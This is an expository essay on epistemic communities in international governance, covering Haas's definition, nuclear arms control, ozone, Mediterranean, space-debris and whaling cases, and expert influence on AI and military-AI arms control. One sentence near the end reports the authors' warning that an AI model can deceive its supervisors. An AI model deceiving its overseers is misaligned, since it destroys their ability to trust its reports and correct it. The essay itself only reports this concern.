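# Expert communities and their influence on international AI governance

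## What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

International AI governance is the set of talks, institutions and agreements through which states try to settle common rules for artificial intelligence. Few of the ministers and diplomats involved could say for themselves what an advanced AI model can do or how it might cause harm, so they ask people who study these questions. Political scientists examined how much such experts shape outcomes on ozone, whaling, banking and nuclear weapons long before anyone asked the same about AI. They call a group of experts who share a view of a problem and a policy aim an "epistemic community", from the Greek word for knowledge.

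According to Cross (2013) in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term "epistemic community" in 1968, and Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations to describe groups of scientists. Scholars now cite the definition that his son, Peter M. Haas (1992), gave in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite this introduction, and found that scholars rarely check whether the experts they write about meet the definition. More often they use the term loosely for anybody who advises on policy, which makes it so broad that it explains very little.

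### The four features

Haas defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can speak with authority on the knowledge needed to make policy in that domain. Its members may come from several disciplines, but four things unite them. A group of doctors, traffic engineers and statisticians who want cars to go more slowly past schools can illustrate each one.

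Their principled beliefs are the values that give them a reason to act. They think a child's safety matters more than a minute of a driver's time, and accident statistics could not prove this to someone who disagreed.

Their causal beliefs are about what causes the problem and what a given policy would do about it. The group thinks that speed, more than poor lighting or careless children, causes the serious injuries, and that a lower speed limit would therefore prevent many of them.

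Notions of validity are the standards members use to decide whether a claim in their field is established. The group accepts a comparison of injury records before and after a change in the limit, but not one parent's alarming story. Members set these standards themselves. Ernst Haas wanted tests that people outside the community could share, but his son Peter doubted that such universal tests exist and settled for internal ones. Peter added that outsiders may well agree that the experts have standards, even if they can't apply those standards themselves.

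A policy enterprise is the practical goal that members apply their knowledge to. In this example, it is a low speed limit on every street with a school, along with the testimony and drafting involved in getting one. Haas assumed that members do this work because they believe it will make people better off.

Experts outside the natural sciences can form an epistemic community, although the concept is often misread as excluding them. Haas said so explicitly, and Cross would admit diplomats, judges and senior military officers, on the ground that professionalism rather than science holds such groups together. The knowledge that members agree on also need not be true, though readers often assume it must be. Haas, who was studying political influence, said this plainly. A group could therefore be wrong even if it had all four features and persuaded every government.

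The definition does not cover groups that have only three of the four features, or specify which feature matters most. Haas wrote in one passage that any knowledge-based group may have common standards of validity and a common enterprise, which implies that principled and causal beliefs are what distinguish an epistemic community. Dunlop, reading across his work, finds that he treats causal beliefs and notions of validity as the two essential features. Cross proposes asking how strong a community is rather than whether it exists, judging by its members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. This is a sensible solution, but it makes it harder to conclude that a given group of experts is not an epistemic community at all.

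### Professions, interest groups and bureaucracies

To mark epistemic communities off from their neighbours, Haas drew a grid with principled beliefs on one side and causal beliefs on the other.

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

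Members of a profession can share knowledge without sharing goals, so a profession is not necessarily an epistemic community. A country's traffic engineers, for example, learned the same formulas and would mostly agree on how speed affects stopping distance, but some design school crossings and others design motorways, and their training doesn't give them a common goal. Haas similarly described economists as a profession, within which a subgroup such as the Keynesians might form an epistemic community. Cross adds that one profession can contain several such communities with opposed goals.

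The parents' association is an interest group. Its members all want children to be safer, but some blame speeding and others blame parked vans. They can keep campaigning together without ever agreeing on the cause.

The roads department is a bureaucracy, and according to Haas, bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. He still expected members of an epistemic community to seek jobs in them and use the leverage that came with those jobs. An official remains a member of the community as long as they keep giving the advice that follows from its beliefs, even when different advice would please their superiors or help their career.

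He drew a second grid that replaces the two kinds of belief with common interests and an agreed body of knowledge. The results are nearly the same, except that coalitions of bureaucrats now fall in the same category as interest groups, because their members share interests but have no agreed body of knowledge.

Haas's scheme is weakest at separating epistemic communities from interest groups. An industry lobby can have a coherent causal theory and hired experts to defend it, so from the outside it may look much like an epistemic community. Haas therefore distinguished the two by their behaviour. If anomalies undermined the group's causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. Dunlop quotes an earlier version of this idea, in which the experts "retract their advice or suspend judgement".

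Suppose good evidence showed that the lower speed limit had only moved the fast traffic, and the injuries, to the next street. The doctors and statisticians should then stop recommending it, at least until they understood what had happened. The parents outside the school have no such duty and could keep their banner up without hypocrisy. Members of an epistemic community need not withdraw immediately. They may first argue hard among themselves and reach a revised consensus, but they should fall silent if they cannot settle the matter.

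This test is useful in principle but hard to run, because it yields a result only if a serious anomaly turns up, which may not happen for decades. Members also apply their own standards of validity, so they decide whether a finding counts as an anomaly. A researcher can instead look for smaller signs that people follow the evidence even when it conflicts with their interests or values. Haas's examples include company scientists who held to their findings about the atmosphere against their employer's immediate economic needs, and C. Everett Koop, a United States Surgeon General who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. These anecdotes about individuals do not establish that whole communities behave this way.

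### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas thought the causal logic simple. It runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalisation.

Governments seek out experts when an action has many consequences that officials can only partly estimate, and when one state's success depends on what the others choose. Leaders facing this uncertainty can perhaps list the possible outcomes, but they cannot assign probabilities to them. A chemist, for example, can help a government that needs to know how a gas affects the ozone layer, but not one that wonders whether its rival is bluffing.

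Politicians do not always notice that they lack the knowledge they need. It often takes a crisis or a shock to overcome habit and make them seek help, and a scientific finding reported in the newspapers can be such a shock. Haas gave two reasons why these moments favour experts. Politicians find it hard to tell who their allies are or which policy would keep them in office, so they can rely less than usual on calculations of political advantage. Their ministries' standard procedures may also have stopped working.

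Cross thinks this overstates the importance of crises. She argues that uncertainty is almost permanent in international politics, and that a crisis may lead governments to consult experts more without following their advice more. Experts may also need to be well known before a crisis for anyone to listen to them during it. She seems to be right about this, which is a reason to study what experts do before a crisis. Their decisive work may be years of unnoticed papers and meetings that the crisis only makes visible.

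The experts then interpret the problem for governments. They explain causes and the likely results of different actions, show how one issue bears on another, help to draft policies, and help a state work out its own interests. The last of these is the boldest claim. For example, a coastal state that learns its neighbour's waste washes up on its beaches discovers that it has an interest in a treaty. Experts can name such an interest directly or describe the problem so that leaders can deduce it. They also narrow the choice by ruling some options unworkable, so leaders may never consider them. A government that has changed its mind may then influence others.

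This account assumes that leaders consult experts to learn from them. Haas conceded that officials sometimes seek advice instead to justify a policy they already prefer on political grounds. The experts may then only work out details, anticipate disputes and build support, and officials can blame them if the policy fails. Haas insisted, however, that experts brought in for this purpose sometimes impose their own views and take the policy in a direction its sponsors did not intend.

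Dunlop makes this more precise by separating control over ends from control over means. Some communities form among researchers and bring both a goal and a way of reaching it. Governments assemble others to serve a goal they have already chosen, as European leaders did when they appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to achieve a monetary union. These appointed experts may have considerable influence over the means but almost none over the goal. The relationship can also change over time. In Dunlop's study of growth hormones in farming, European Commission officials at first used their experts in a calculating way but later absorbed some of the experts' outlook. This gives some support to Haas's claim, though it is only one case.

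The last part is institutionalisation, in which members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats and their ideas become part of rules and budgets. Cooperation can then continue after the balance of power that first produced it has changed. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, held that the influence of such communities persists mainly in this way. In the extreme case, Dunlop notes, officials may follow an established body of experts out of habit. But Adler and Haas, the founders of the approach, also thought the outcome depended on how far states put their power behind the practices that experts devise, and Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how much of the experts' programme survives.

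### How to show that experts made the difference

If a government consults experts and later does roughly what they recommended, that doesn't prove the experts influenced the decision. A town that lowers its speed limit after doctors recommend it may have done so because of the doctors, or because an election was close and the signs were cheap.

Haas called the techniques for telling these apart "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher first identifies the members, who tend to be the people whose names recur on lists of delegates, or who draft the background reports and brief the diplomats. The researcher then establishes what they believed from their early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews. When the experts use mathematical models, comparing the models is quicker, because people whose models contain the same key variables and equations probably belong together. Finally,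 the researcher follows the members' actions over time and tries to show that a decision maker's reasoning changed at particular dates after contact with them.

A group's early documents matter because, as Dunlop warns, the group may refine its position to gain access to decision makers. A researcher who starts with the negotiations would then find experts and officials in agreement, and would credit the experts with persuading officials to whose views they had in fact adapted.

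Haas wanted studies comparing countries and organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, and comparing the same government before, during and after their activity. If positions changed only where the experts were active, the case for their influence is stronger. It is still not conclusive, because experts gather where ministries already fund their field and care about the problem, and that existing concern may explain both the experts' activity and the strict rules.

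The researcher also has to consider rival causes by asking which other outcomes were realistic, whether the experts' work ruled them out, and whether domestic politics, economic cost or pressure from a stronger state would explain the decision equally well. Imagining the same negotiation without the experts is a legitimate way to test this, and Dunlop thinks scholars underuse it. The experts' own politics and nationality can also be a rival cause. She cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, by Mitchell and colleagues, in which political values on the left-right scale and national context both mattered for the policies the scientists preferred. Where that is so, the expert advice a government follows may reflect its own national outlook.

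### Access, agenda, text and behaviour

Claims about influence often go wrong at a simpler point, because "influence" covers at least four different outcomes.

Access means that officials invite experts to brief them, speak at a meeting or join a delegation. Agenda-setting means that states take up a topic, or a particular way of describing it, because experts presented it to them. Adopted text means that negotiators write the experts' idea into a declaration, a resolution or a treaty. Changed state behaviour means that a government does something it would not otherwise have done, such as passing a law, abandoning a weapon or paying for inspectors.

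Access, agenda-setting, influence on text and influence on behaviour each need different evidence. An attendance list shows only access. Showing agenda-setting requires finding the idea among the experts before it appears in official papers, and showing influence on text requires comparing drafts. Showing influence on behaviour requires the full set of tracing and comparison methods. Each of the first three can also occur without the next, since governments can invite experts they intend to ignore or sign a sentence that commits them to nothing. Critics whose work Cross surveys complain that scholars have too often taken even access for granted. She also reports Kal Raustiala's finding that experts persuade more readily when they try to shape the terms of the initial debate than when they try to shape the decision itself. This suggests that experts will succeed more often at setting agendas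 than at changing behaviour.

Dunlop goes further and argues that international policy coordination is the wrong measure. The famous cases show the most that experts can achieve, and she would rather ask what decision makers learned. This is fair for the study of experts in general, but learning is not enough to show whether the rules on AI have changed, since a well-informed minister may still do nothing.

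Experts may also have influenced negotiations that ended without an agreement. Haas cites negotiations over international commodity arrangements in which experts were coming to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. If the experts had any effect there, they helped prevent a treaty.

### The AI case and three predictions

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They work in universities, companies, non-profits and government institutes. Whether they form one epistemic community is an open question. They try to reach governments mainly through four forums: the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023; the United Nations, where a scientific panel of 40 experts reports to the member states; the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets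 without a human operator; and talks between the United States and China, both official talks and unofficial meetings of experts, known as "Track II" dialogues.

Political scientists disagree about what efforts like these can achieve. One view is that experts change what states want. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control did this. If this view holds for AI, we would expect governments that receive expert advice to shift towards aims that their earlier interests would not have predicted, and to keep their new positions after the experts are no longer involved.

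A second view is that power and interests determine whose advice counts. If so, governments would choose experts who suit them and drop those whose advice starts to hurt their interests, and advice would have the most effect where powerful states stand to gain from it. Replacing one group of experts with another would change the resulting agreement very little.

According to the third view, expert authority depends on how the problem is framed and which bodies have the standing to say who is an expert on it. If this is right, the same finding from the same people will influence one forum and not another, even when the same powerful states take part in both.

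## The case that experts change what states want

Defenders of the view that experts change what states want rely mainly on three histories, one by Emanuel Adler about nuclear missiles and two by Peter Haas about the Mediterranean Sea and the ozone layer. Both men founded the approach and had a stake in its success, so other possible causes of each result deserve consideration.

### Nuclear arms control

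In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with missiles, and both were developing interceptors to shoot such missiles down. Soviet leaders thought these defenses were a good thing to have. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not check such beliefs against experience. Adler argues that leaders' expectations therefore came from theories and models supplied by a group of American experts.

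These experts, who included the economist Thomas Schelling and several physicists, believed that a shield could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds interceptors that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000 missiles. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 100. The enemy knows this too, so it will build more missiles, or in a crisis it may fire early for fear of losing them. On this theory, both sides are safer if neither has a shield.

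The experts reached their own government easily because, as Cross points out, it had initially selected the group. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, came to share their doubts about missile defence. The Soviet government was harder to reach. One channel was the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At the 1964 meeting in Udaipur, India, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the engineer Jack Ruina presented the argument against missile defence to their Soviet colleagues. The colleagues did not accept it at first, but some held senior positions in Soviet science and could take it to officials at home. Because the Soviet state was so centralised, outsiders had few ways to reach its leaders, but an idea that did reach them then faced fewer opponents.

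At a summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument and insisted that missile defence was moral. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

The best evidence for the experts' influence is the order of events. American specialists held the idea first, then the American government, then the Soviet government. The content of the agreement is also evidence, because the two states chose to limit their defences and stay vulnerable, which few people would have thought of without the theory. Fear of ruin alone might have led them to try to abolish their missiles or outbuild each other.

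The strongest rival explanation is that missile defence was expensive and did not work well. An attacker could overwhelm interceptors by adding warheads, which cost less. Soviet leaders may also have feared losing a race in defences after the United States Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969. Cost and rivalry explain the timing of the treaty at least as well as Adler's account does. They explain less well why Soviet leaders stopped regarding a shield as harmless, though Soviet generals might have reached that conclusion without Pugwash. The experts probably supplied the form of the bargain, while cost and rivalry made both governments willing to strike one.

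Nobody could test the theory, but Cross, drawing on Adler, notes that policymakers treated it as proven and so made it self-fulfilling, because two governments that both expect restraint to keep the peace have a reason to show restraint. The treaty held for thirty years, long after most of the people who designed it had left government. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

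### The Mediterranean

In the early 1970s the countries around the Mediterranean shared a polluted sea, but some were rich and others poor, and several were enemies. In 1975 they adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and a year later they adopted the Barcelona Convention. Its early protocols covered dumping by ships and aircraft, and emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 the governments added a protocol on pollution from land, which cost much more to control because it included sewage from coastal cities and waste from factories.

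The experts here were ecologists and marine scientists, who wanted governments to deal with all sources of pollution together. UNEP paid for monitoring and equipped laboratories in poorer countries, which gave scientists there data, foreign colleagues and some standing with their ministries. Haas (1989) argues in *Do regimes matter?* that the plan empowered these experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. So the experts gained most of their influence after the first agreement, and then used it to obtain stronger and broader rules.

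Haas supports this argument by comparing the coastal states. All of them bordered the same sea and could take part in the same UN programme, but the experts gained influence in only some governments. If the treaty alone had changed policy, the change should have been similar everywhere. If France, the strongest state in the region, had forced it, the change should have been greatest in the countries that depended on France. Haas found instead that policy changed most where the experts had become established. Algeria's government, for example, had seen pollution control as a threat to its industrial growth. It joined the convention only in 1981, and it became more cooperative as marine scientists became established in its administration.

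This is better evidence than the missile case because it includes governments that the experts did not win over. The usual objection to such comparisons still applies, because a government already worried about its beaches, perhaps after complaints from tourists, might both hire marine scientists and tighten its rules.

A second rival explanation is that groups backed the plan because they benefited from it. Adler and Haas acknowledge that the ecologists designed a programme with enough in it for other groups to gain from supporting it. A ministry might have signed to get a new laboratory. The ecologists would still have had influence, since they designed the programme, but it would have come through bargaining and might not have changed what the ministry wanted.

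The change in policy is also weak evidence of the sea's condition. Critics of the plan complain that governments chose measures their administrations could manage, without asking whether these were enough to protect the sea.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large share of the ozone above Antarctica disappeared every spring.

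*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes the experts in this case as a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and Farman alongside Robert Watson of NASA and two US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick led the American delegation in the treaty talks. Some members already worked in government, so the community had little need to seek access to it.

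In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they decided to phase these gases out. Haas claims that the experts affected how soon the rules came and how strict they were, though not that they produced the treaty alone. They gathered evidence and passed it to governments and manufacturers, and their methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking over some of the channels for making decisions. In his account, their effect on the American government and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mattered most.

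A sceptic would argue that the experts succeeded because the strongest state, the United States, and the largest company, DuPont, stood to gain from what they advised. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American companies had an interest in their foreign competitors facing the same limits. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes, which would sell better once CFCs were illegal.

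The timing partly supports both sides. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, only days after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over much of the world. DuPont's commercial position had hardly changed in those few days, so the science very probably affected the timing. But the treaty had already been adopted in 1987. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in a history of the ozone negotiations, places major changes in scientific understanding after the protocol's adoption. The diplomats therefore acted before the science was settled. Either the experts had persuaded them to act on a well-supported warning, or acting had become cheap enough that proof mattered little. Karen Litfin later reexamined the case and gave more weight to how the experts framed the danger.

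Another difficulty is that the membership list includes Benedick, the chief American negotiator, which makes the claim that the community influenced him true almost by definition. A stricter test would be to count only the scientists as experts and examine when officials like Benedick came to agree with them.

### Cohesion and the conditions for persuasion

Similar efforts have also failed. Many of the people who had worked on the ozone treaty moved on to climate change, hoping to repeat their success, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 achieved much less. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, examines programmes that a network of scientists and strategists had supported. Many of those programmes eventually faltered. An account of expert influence therefore has to cover both whether experts can persuade governments and when they do.

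Cross revised Haas's approach in 2013. Haas had asked mainly whether a group had recognised expertise and shared its knowledge. Cross thinks expertise matters, but that relationships and persuasion inside the group matter more for its strength. She hypothesises that the more cohesive a community is, the more it will influence policy.

She gives two reasons. Experts who trust one another and share professional habits can settle their disagreements before they meet ministers, even when they start with very different views on the substance. When they then agree in public, outsiders take the agreement as a sign that they are right. Ministers often can't judge the underlying work, and Cross remarks that they can't always tell real scientists from people who claim to be scientists. But they can see whether the experts agree. In the nineteenth century, for example, scientists disagreed about whether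 a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and governments adopted international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists reached a consensus.

Her own research includes a more unusual example. The senior officers who represent their countries on the European Union's military committee share similar training and careers, and they usually agree easily. When an officer's government sends him firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, he often stays away and sends a deputy to read them out. This illustrates loyalty to a group, but these officers already represent governments, so their agreement is weaker evidence about scientists who have to persuade governments from outside.

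The missile case fits the hypothesis only partly. Adler described the arms control community as several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. They evidently needed to agree on only a few points, such as the danger of missile defence. Success may also produce cohesion, since a group that governments listen to has more reason to stay together.

Even a cohesive expert community may have little influence if the circumstances are wrong. Cross took the findings of earlier scholars that Anthony Zito had collected and sorted them into five groups of conditions.

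| Group of conditions | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is new, complex or politically prominent, or decision makers are unhappy with past policy |
| Political opportunity | they have access to all the necessary top decision makers and can anticipate what other actors will do |
| Phase of the policy process | they try to shape the early debate, or work on a technical stage of the decision |
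| Coalition building | they share professional norms and high status, and their competitors are less united or less sure of their aims |
| Policy field coherence | respected numerical data exist, the issue concerns natural systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions |

These conditions come from separate studies of different subjects, and nobody had tested them as a set. The ozone case meets nearly all of them. In the missile case, the experts prevailed even though much of the last group was missing. They had no data on nuclear wars and were predicting how two governments would behave. The conditions are best read as helpful, though apparently not all are necessary.

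### A test on space debris

Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, applied Cross's ideas to dead satellites, spent rockets and fragments orbiting the Earth. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, members of the International Astronautical Federation, warned that such objects would collide and break into pieces that would cause further collisions. Machoň followed the subject through the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space from 1978 to about 2014.

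He first checked whether four organisations contained epistemic communities in Cross's sense. The Astronautical Federation, the Committee on Space Research and the International Institute of Space Law were non-governmental. The fourth was the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, whose members are states and space agencies. He judged each by its common culture, its selection and training of members, and its meetings. All four passed, although the inter-agency committee only partly met the standard for selecting members.

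The non-governmental experts then spent some fifteen years getting states to discuss the problem. In 1979 Luboš Perek, a Czechoslovak astronomer who had also headed the UN's space office, raised it in an internal UN study. Later studies used telescope counts of objects, which rose from about 4,500 in 1980 to more than 7,100 in 1987. They also used accidents, such as the 1978 crash of Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada. In 1989 some delegations wanted the subject on the agenda while others thought it premature, and it became a regular item only in 1994. Machoň thinks it would probably never have reached the committee without these experts.

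The non-governmental groups had less success with the rules. They wanted states to prevent new debris and also to remove what was already in orbit. In 2002 states asked the inter-agency committee to draft technical measures. The committee covered only prevention because it expected national delegations to reject anything more, given the cost and the possible disruption of military activities in space. The guidelines that the UN endorsed in 2007 followed this narrower version and were not legally binding. In January of that year China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating about 2,500 fragments. When experts tried to bring anti-satellite weapons into the debris talks, states replied that the subject belonged to another forum.

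Machoň concludes that epistemic communities influence how states manage outer space, but he concedes that documents alone cannot prove what caused the decisions. His evidence for agenda-setting is good, since the idea appears in the experts' papers years before it appears on the official agenda. His evidence on Cross's main hypothesis is much weaker. His standard for a common culture counts things like a shared name and logo, which almost any organisation has. All four groups met it, so he could not compare cohesive experts with divided ones. He had expected the inter-agency committee's looser selection of members to reduce its influence, yet its draft was the one states adopted. This suggests being close to governments mattered more than cohesion.

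### The view applied to AI

Two scholars applied this view to AI before the present round of summits and UN bodies existed. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first two were that organised epistemic communities can be effective in bringing about arms control, and that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions. The third was that many military uses of AI would be open to "normal accidents", which arise from the ordinary working of complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He therefore thought promises of "meaningful human control" over such systems were largely inadequate. If he was right, a community of experts could persuade states to adopt the wording it wanted, and much of the danger would remain.

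The comparison also appealed to people outside universities. *Linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Adler's article to members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Its author saw many similarities between the movement and the arms control experts. Readers who saw themselves in Adler's story had an obvious reason to like it, but their resemblance to those experts does not show whether governments will respond to them in the same way.

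In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed what AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners had done since 2013, mostly in the United States and Europe. They had signed open letters, founded research centres, helped bring the issue of autonomous weapons to diplomats in Geneva, and protested against their employers' contracts. Belfield then assessed Cross's five groups of conditions one by one and judged that all of them applied.

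AI was new, complex and politically prominent. Its experts had access to leading politicians and company executives, and had foreseen the positions of national delegations in the talks on autonomous weapons. They could cite respected statistics on, for example, how often a system makes mistakes or treats groups unequally, although nobody had data on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons. They had entered the debate early enough to shape its terms, and they were more united than those who thought the concerns exaggerated.

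Belfield expected some of this to fade as AI became less of a novelty and the terms of debate hardened. He thought the subject might also become more political. He wrote that the "window of influence may be shrinking", though he did not expect it to close. He was least sure about unity, and thought that those who wanted researchers to work with the armed forces might turn out to be the more cohesive and determined group.

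Belfield's definition of the AI community makes the verdict easier to reach because it includes campaigners and technology workers. Some of the successes he described came from pressure on employers at a time when skilled staff were scarce. Google, for instance, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, an American military AI programme, after about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Belfield treated bargaining power and expertise as separate explanations. A company may give way to staff because they are hard to replace, without having learned anything from them.

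He also suggested that the protests had complicated relations between American technology firms and the military, perhaps lastingly, but later events have contradicted this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that by 2024 defence contractors had formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build military tools on their most advanced models. His doubt that the community would stay united on military work looks better founded than his optimism about what the protests had achieved.

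In a June 2026 position paper, Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but that its present methods are inadequate for AI, so AI researchers must take a leading part in developing new ones. They cite Adler, Haas and Cross and present Pugwash as an example for AI researchers. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but wrote in a personal capacity.

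Their best argument concerns verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its promises. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts solved this with a device that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model will not escalate a conflict. Researchers can examine some of a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Diplomats cannot develop such methods themselves, so states will need the researchers if they ever want a treaty on military AI.

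The authors propose studying whether the computing power behind a military system is a good guide to its danger, since inspectors might be able to measure it. They also want expert communities to include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders, and they suggest that AI systems themselves might take part. Including AI systems would be in tension with the authors' own warnings that a model can deceive its supervisors.

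Fujimoto and Benz fairly present the objections to their position. Transparency can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think arms control does nothing to settle the conflicts that make states arm. After decades of negotiation, governments still have no formal system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military ends, as AI research also does. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that such obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent, but they concede that the time for formal limits may not have come. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research, which require governments to give up much less. Adler's experts had at least some officials in Washington who wanted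 a limit and needed a theory to justify it. Better verification tools would make an AI treaty enforceable but would not by themselves give governments a reason to want one.

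## The case that power and interests decide whose advice counts

People who think power and interests decide whose advice counts start from the observation that governments can pick experts who will help write the limits they want on a technology, and can find other experts or ignore them all when they don't want limits. Many of these people are realists, political scientists who hold that states chiefly pursue security and power. In their view, experts can show a government the most efficient way to reach its goal, or make its decision look respectable, but they rarely change the goal.

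Haas described this position in his introduction to the 1992 volume because some contributors drew on it. They presumed that leaders defer to technical advice only when it serves the leaders' existing goals and helps them build larger coalitions. Haas also reported older research that supports this view. Studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. Studies of technical cooperation between states had found that governments guarded their independence as closely on technical matters as on military ones, and became less willing to coordinate as they learned the political drawbacks.

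Even technical decisions affect who benefits and who loses. A chemist can measure the sulphur that leaves a power station's chimney, but the measurement can't settle whether the station's customers should pay to reduce it or the people downwind should live with it.

### The postwar monetary settlement

Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, asks how Britain and the United States agreed on rules for the world economy during the Second World War. The US State Department, under Cordell Hull, wanted free trade and an end to imperial preference, under which Britain and its empire gave one another better terms than they gave outsiders. British ministers wanted above all to protect employment at home. Their trade talks ended in deadlock.

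Economists at the British and American treasuries, led by John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, then moved the negotiations from trade to money. They agreed that countries should keep their currencies stable and exchangeable, that an international fund should help countries through short-term payment difficulties, and that governments should remain free to fight unemployment. These ideas became the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944.

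Haas read this as a limiting case, in which experts could agree "only in those areas removed from the political whirl". The earlier trade talks support his reading, since Keynes also took part in those and his expertise did not prevent a deadlock.

The terms of the agreement also reflected the balance of power. Keynes wanted an international clearing union that could create $25 billion to $30 billion of a new currency, which creditor countries, mainly the United States, would have had to accept as payment. White's plan limited each creditor's obligation to its own subscription, and the American subscription in the final agreement was $2.75 billion. The British conceded the limit in September 1943. They won more freedom to change their exchange rate, but many of the other compromises also followed White's plan.

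Politicians had chosen the experts, too. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, recruited economists who shared the Roosevelt administration's belief in planning. Specialists close to the bankers had their own proposals, including one tied to gold, but the administration distrusted bankers and these specialists had little influence. The consensus among the experts was therefore partly a result of which experts were included. Ikenberry himself says the group was not fully an epistemic community, because the negotiations had created it.

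Ikenberry nevertheless credits experts with more influence than Haas's label suggests. He argues that American power explains why the postwar economy was open, but that several kinds of open economy would have suited American interests, and the State Department had wanted a different kind from the one adopted. He calls the economists' ideas crucial in showing the two governments what they had in common. However, he thinks the ideas prevailed less because of their technical merit than because free traders and planners could each find something in them to like.

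Ikenberry also says his argument would be undermined if leaders already had well-developed views and merely called on economists who shared them, or if they would have reached roughly the same settlement without the economists. Morgenthau's recruitment comes close to the first case. But Morgenthau disliked Keynesian ideas about government spending and still ended up with a Treasury full of Keynesians, so he did not simply hire people who agreed with him.

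### Whaling

In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, Peterson (1992) follows three groups that competed over several decades to influence governments in the International Whaling Commission, which regulates catches: managers of the whaling industry, environmentalists, and cetologists (natural scientists who study whales). Peterson finds that the cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then the industry had more influence than they did, and afterwards the environmentalists did.

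Interests explain much of how governments responded to scientific advice on whaling. Between 1950 and 1963, a blue whale sold for both oil and meat earned its catcher $11,250 on average, and companies wanted generous quotas. By the late 1960s, whales had become scarce and the price of their oil had fallen, so governments could follow scientific advice at less cost to their industries. In 1974, the International Whaling Commission adopted a stricter procedure for setting catches.

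Environmentalists wanted to end all commercial whaling, even of stocks that some scientists thought could withstand it. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982. Supporters and opponents of whaling had both courted small states' votes. Observers documented some cases of Japanese promises and threats, and the Seychelles reportedly received money from a foundation that opposed whaling.

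American power then helped enforce the result. United States law allowed the government to restrict fish imports from countries that undermined the commission's decisions, and to cut their fishing quotas in American waters, as it did to the Soviet Union in 1985 and 1986. Peterson considers American pressure central to both the 1974 and the 1982 changes.

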